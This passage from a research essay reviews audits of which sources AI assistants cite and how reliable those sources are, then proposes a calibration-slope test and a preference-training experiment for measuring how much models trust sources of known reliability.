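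Track records do not help much when the prisoner's account conflicts with the prison service's. A prison service may be right about every release date and still be unreliable about its own guards, and there may be no independent record of what happened. In such cases an assistant could report both accounts and explain what each source could have known, without deciding which source to trust.

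## How could calibrated source trust be measured?

The best-known tests of how finished assistants use sources are audits, which record the websites that assistants cite and look up how those websites are rated. Audits can show that an assistant cites bad sources, but measuring how much it trusts them requires an experiment that controls what the sources say and how often they are right.

### What citation audits have found

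In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions to eight assistants, Google Search and three search tools designed for AI systems. They collected 3,996 sources and had a language model score each from 1 to 5 on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, layout, the website's reputation, and how openly the page identifies its author and its owner. GPT-5's sources had the highest overall score, 89 out of 100. Google's top five results scored 80, which put Google seventh of the twelve. On 45 pages that two graduate students also scored, the model's scores differed from theirs by about half a point or less on every measure except freshness, where the average difference was 0.9.

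*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Some prompts came from a user who wanted to check the claim and others from one who already believed it. The study rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 websites. It also split each answer into separate statements and used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported them.

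| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Statements that any cited page supports | Statements that a credible page supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

GPT-5 switched to slower reasoning on its own in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 86% of its citations were to credible sites, compared with 70% in the others. The questions in those 58 conversations may have had better sources available, so the difference does not show that reasoning improved GPT-5's choice of sources.

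In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) gave 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four assistants, using the versions available in May 2026. They scored each cited source by its type, such as scholarly, journalistic or informal, and by whether a state controlled it. Separately, an AI judge checked the claims in each answer.

| Assistant | Source quality (0–100) | Answers with no false claim | Claims judged false |
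|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 4.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 3.07% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 0.85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 3.62% |

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. In September 2026, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with questions about the American midterm elections involving 12 partisan sites made to look like local news. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, and the number that cited such a site ranged from 7 for Grok (29.2%) to 17 for ChatGPT (70.8%).

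Because the questions involved those 12 sites, the 48.2% does not measure how often chatbots cite such sites when people ask about elections in general. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### What citations don't reveal

An assistant usually cites pages that its search tool returned, so an ordinary audit cannot separate the model's effect from the search tool's. Jin and colleagues tested one DeepSeek model with two search tools. The pages it cited scored an average of 4.09 for factual accuracy with Tavily and 4.56 with Gensee. For a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering, the averages were 4.60 with Tavily and 4.47 with Gensee. On one shopping question that the researchers examined, the reasoning model had identified what Tavily's results lacked and searched again. One of the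 researchers works for Gensee's developer, but the reasoning model's result does not favour Gensee.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on questions drawn from the same day's BBC News reports. According to a summary on a Social Science Research Council website, more than 70% of the errors were retrieval failures, not reasoning failures. When answering questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi outlet. They may have trusted Wikipedia more, or their search tools may have returned few Hindi pages.

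The same ambiguity affects the election results from NewsGuard's audit, in which left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks published much more often during that period, which would give search tools more of their pages to find. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers picked up such websites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Google could do this by filtering search results, without changing how much its models trust any site.

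Comparing assistants with ordinary search engines helps a little. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), most AI search engines returned sites with credibility ratings between those of Bing's and Google's results, though Gemini and ChatGPT were exceptions. A better audit would save every page the search tool returned and compare the pages the assistant cited with those it did not, much as Song and colleagues did for shopping.

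An outlet's rating also doesn't measure how likely a particular claim is to be true. On NewsBench, Claude had the best sources, but 41% of its answers contained a false claim. GPT-5.5 had weaker sources and far fewer errors. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes a stronger conclusion from Forum AI, the company behind NewsBench, that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to hide errors. The published averages do not support this, because Grok had both the weakest sources and the most answers with errors.

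The accuracy figures are uncertain. Human experts agreed only moderately about which claims were false, and the AI judge sometimes rejected claims that the experts accepted. The judge also ran partly on GPT-5.5, one of the assistants it was judging, so it may have missed errors they shared. Even so, GPT-5.5's lead is large, and the results are good evidence that source ratings cannot replace measurements of accuracy.

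Ratings are least useful for new websites. The Alaska Independent, one of the partisan sites that Novaknown describes, was registered less than four months before NewsGuard published its audit. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of their percentages, so an assistant could cite a new propaganda site without lowering its score.

Another problem with audits that use debunked claims is that the assistant can look up the verdict. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, between 16% and 35% of the assistants' citations were to fact-checking sites. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search cited fact-checking sites more than any other kind of site. Relying on fact-checkers is sensible, but it does not show how the assistant would weigh a newspaper against an anonymous post when no fact-checker has written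 about the claim.

An assistant can cite a propaganda site in order to say that it is wrong, and if trust were measured by counting citations, this would be wrongly counted as a fault. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, yet the chatbots failed less often. The comparison is rough, because a chatbot could fail by repeating a false narrative, whereas a search engine failed if its relevant links offered only false information.

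Checking which statements a page supports gets closer to measuring influence. Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sources, but when it cited at least one, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements in its answer. Such support does not establish that the page caused the answer, as Khan and Bhuyan's test with the Batman cartoon showed.

### The calibration slope

A direct test avoids these problems by giving the model invented sources whose reliability the experimenter knows. Suppose three agencies report on whether fictional factories have closed, and they are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. For each claim $h$, the experimenter records the model's log-odds without a report, adds a report from source $s$, and records them again. The shift is

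$$\Delta_s = \log\frac{P(h \mid s \text{ asserts } h)}{P(\neg h \mid s \text{ asserts } h)} - \log\frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)}$$

The odds formula gives an ideal shift of $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$ for a source with reliability $r$, which is 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20 for the three agencies. The experimenter plots the measured shifts against the ideal ones and fits a straight line. A calibrated model's line has a slope of 1 and passes through the origin.

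In the invented results below, the model gives both answers a probability of 0.5 before it sees a report.

| Agency's reliability | Ideal shift | Measured shift | Probability the model gives the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

The slope is about 0.11. This model ranks the agencies correctly but hardly distinguishes between them, trusting the worst too much and the best too little. The correlation between its shifts and the agencies' reliability is 1, so it would get a perfect score for source discernment. The line's intercept is 0.86, so the model would assign a probability of about 0.70 to a claim from a source that is no better than a coin toss.

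Both numbers matter because if every shift were too large by 1, the slope would still be a perfect 1, but the model would give claims from the worst agency a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.60. The test should therefore include a source that is right half the time, which should produce no shift, and a source that is usually wrong, which should produce a negative shift.

The ideal shift also depends on the information the prompt gives about the source. If the prompt states that an agency is right 90% of the time, the ideal shift is 2.20. If the prompt shows only that the agency was right nine times out of ten, the rule for learning from a record gives 1.61. A record of 900 right out of 1,000 gives 2.19. A model should therefore shift less after the short record.

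Preference training can make a model more certain about everything, as the calculation for the two shops showed. The experimenter can check for this with a question that involves no testimony, such as by telling the model that 90 of 100 factories on a list have closed and that the factory in question was picked from the list at random. The log-odds should again be 2.20. If the model's log-odds are three times too large both here and after the agencies' reports, the model is overconfident in general rather than too trusting of sources.

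When a company doesn't let researchers see its model's probabilities, an experimenter can ask the model to state a probability, or let it choose between answering and declining. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing and declining earns 0.7. A calibrated model that tries to maximize its score will answer when the report comes from an agency that is right 75% or 90% of the time, and decline when it comes from the agency that is right 60% of the time. The model in the table would answer every time, because it gives every claim a probability above 0.7.

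The test needs many questions. If each average shift has a standard error of 0.1, the slope has a standard error of about 0.08, and a slope of 0.11 would be hard to tell from zero. Halving the standard error takes four times as many independent questions, so spreading the agencies' reliabilities further apart may be easier.

Measuring accuracy alone would be simpler but much less informative. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes an experiment in which labelling passages with their origin raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. Such small changes could mean that the model ignored the labels, or that they misled it about as often as they helped.

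### Copies, subjects, prestige and switching

A model could have a slope of 1 for single reports and still treat a copied report as new evidence. To test for this, the experimenter adds a second report that agrees with the first, from a source that is also right 75% of the time. If the second source checked the factory itself, its report should add 1.10 to the log-odds. If it copied the first report, its report should add nothing. Suppose it copies half the time and otherwise checks for itself. The probability that it agrees with the first report is then 0.875 if that report is right and 0.625 if it is wrong, so its agreement should add $\log(0.875/0.625)$, or 0.34.

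Some prompts should state that one report copies another, and others should only include clues, such as a shared spelling mistake. A model that discounts copies only when the prompt identifies them can apply the rule but fails to detect copying from clues. Huang warns that several retrieved passages may derive from one article, and web pages rarely indicate this.

A test of whether trust varies with the subject could use one agency that is right about 90% of birth dates and 60% of occupations, and a second with the opposite record, so that an agency's name alone is not a good guide. The first agency's reports should shift the log-odds by 2.20 for birth dates and 0.41 for occupations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) similarly scores how well six types of source suit ten subjects. In medicine and law, only official and research sources get the top score, and forums and blogs get the lowest. The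 scores have a correlation of 0.94 with experts' opinions, but they are judgments about types of source and don't measure how often each type is right.

Testing whether a prestigious name misleads a model requires names that conflict with the sources' records. The experimenter could give a "National Records Institute" a record of 600 right out of 1,000 and an anonymous account a record of 900 out of 1,000, then swap the records. With records this long, the name should make almost no difference to the model's trust. A record of only five claims would make a poor test, because some extra trust in an official body may then be reasonable. Misleading names also occur on real lookalike news sites, such as the Alaska Independent, whose name is much like that of the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local news outlet.

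A calibrated model should sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but many existing tests count every such switch as a failure. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, and a source that is right 75% of the time asserts the opposite. The probability should fall to 0.57, so the model should keep its answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, the probability should fall to 0.31, and the model should switch even though the source happens to be wrong. A switch is *wrongful* only if the source's reliability did not justify it, as in the first case.

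This calculation assumes that the model's 0.8 confidence is accurate, so the experimenter has to check how often the model is right when it is that confident. Huang recommends testing with correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer. Without the correct passages, a model that ignored every source would look perfect.

### A proposed experiment on preference training

These measures could show whether preference training teaches a model which sources to trust, but nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed here.

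The researchers would first teach one open base model to answer questions, using examples that mention no sources. They would then train it on text about fictional factories from 90 invented sources. Each source would be right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and each of its claims would appear 1, 5 or 20 times. They would assign ten sources to each of the nine combinations, so how often a claim appeared would be unrelated to whether it was true. They would also spread official-sounding names evenly across the combinations.

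For most factories, one later document, such as a final payroll, would show what happened. It would appear only once, so a false claim repeated 20 times would outnumber it. This matters because, in the experiments with TechNews and the invented newspapers, a reliable source was simply one that most of the other text agreed with.

The researchers would then make several copies of the model and apply preference training to each, using the same prompts and the same pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair would follow different sources. Only the labels showing which answer is preferred would differ between copies.

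| Labels | Preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The one that matches what happened |
| Human | The one that paid labellers choose without knowing what happened |
| Reputation | The one that follows the more official-sounding source |
| Repetition | The one whose claim appears more often |
| Random | Decided by a coin toss |

Outcome labels can teach a model which sources to follow, but probably not how much to trust each one. Another copy of the model could therefore learn from pairs of answers that state probabilities. Labelling these pairs one claim at a time would teach it to be overconfident. Suppose a source is right 75% of the time, and one answer gives its claim a probability of 0.75 while the other gives it 0.99. The second answer is closer to the truth whenever the source is right, so it would win 75% of comparisons. Each label should instead be based on the two answers' average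 squared errors over, say, 100 claims from the same source. The expected error is 0.19 for the calibrated answer and 0.25 for the other, so the calibrated answer would almost always win.

The researchers would test every copy immediately before and after preference training, on factories it had never read about. Some reports would come from the 90 sources and others from new sources, with their records given in the prompt. To each copy's shifts, the researchers would fit

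$$\Delta = a + b\,\log\frac{r}{1-r} + c\,\log n$$

where $r$ is the source's reliability and $n$ is the number of identical copies of its report in the prompt. The coefficient $b$ is the calibration slope, $c$ measures repetition bias, and $a$ is the credit that a single report gets regardless of its source. A calibrated model has $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
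| With outcome labels, $b$ moves toward 1 and $c$ toward 0, even for new sources | Preference training can teach a model to trust reliable sources |
| This happens only for the 90 original sources | The model has learned a list of good sources, not how to judge a record |
| $b$ and $c$ both rise | The model has become more responsive to reports in general, including copies |
| Official names gain influence but $b$ does not rise | The model has learned which sources seem credible, not which are reliable |
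| Every copy changes in the same way, including the one with random labels | The training procedure caused the change, not the labels |
| $b$ does not change in any copy | The labels did not teach reliability, or the training was too weak to show it |

To interpret the last result, the researchers would need to train one more copy of the model directly on the correct probabilities. If that copy's slope rose, it would show that the model can learn calibrated trust and that the preference labels were at fault. If its slope did not rise either, the researchers could conclude little about the labels.

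The human labels matter most for real assistants. If $b$ rises with outcome labels but not with human ones, preference training can teach reliability, but ordinary labelling does not. If $b$ rises with both, the labellers must have found enough clues about reliability in the answers, and the researchers should look for those clues. Comparing labellers who look things up with labellers who judge from the answers alone would show how much the checking contributes.

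The researchers should also ask each copy, before and after preference training, which source has the better record. The answers would help show whether the training taught the model something new or brought out what it had already learned.

The prompts measure only how a model weighs the reports they contain. To study internalization, the researchers would train each copy of the model further on new reports, without the outcomes, and then ask it about the factories in those reports with no reports in the prompt. In this version, $n$ would be the number of copies of a report in the training text. The two versions of the test could well give different results.

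A small model might fail where a larger one would succeed, as happened with implicit meta-learning. The researchers should therefore use at least two model sizes and repeat each training run several times. They should also publish their prediction for each set of labels in advance, because with six or more copies and three coefficients, some change in the right direction will probably appear by chance.
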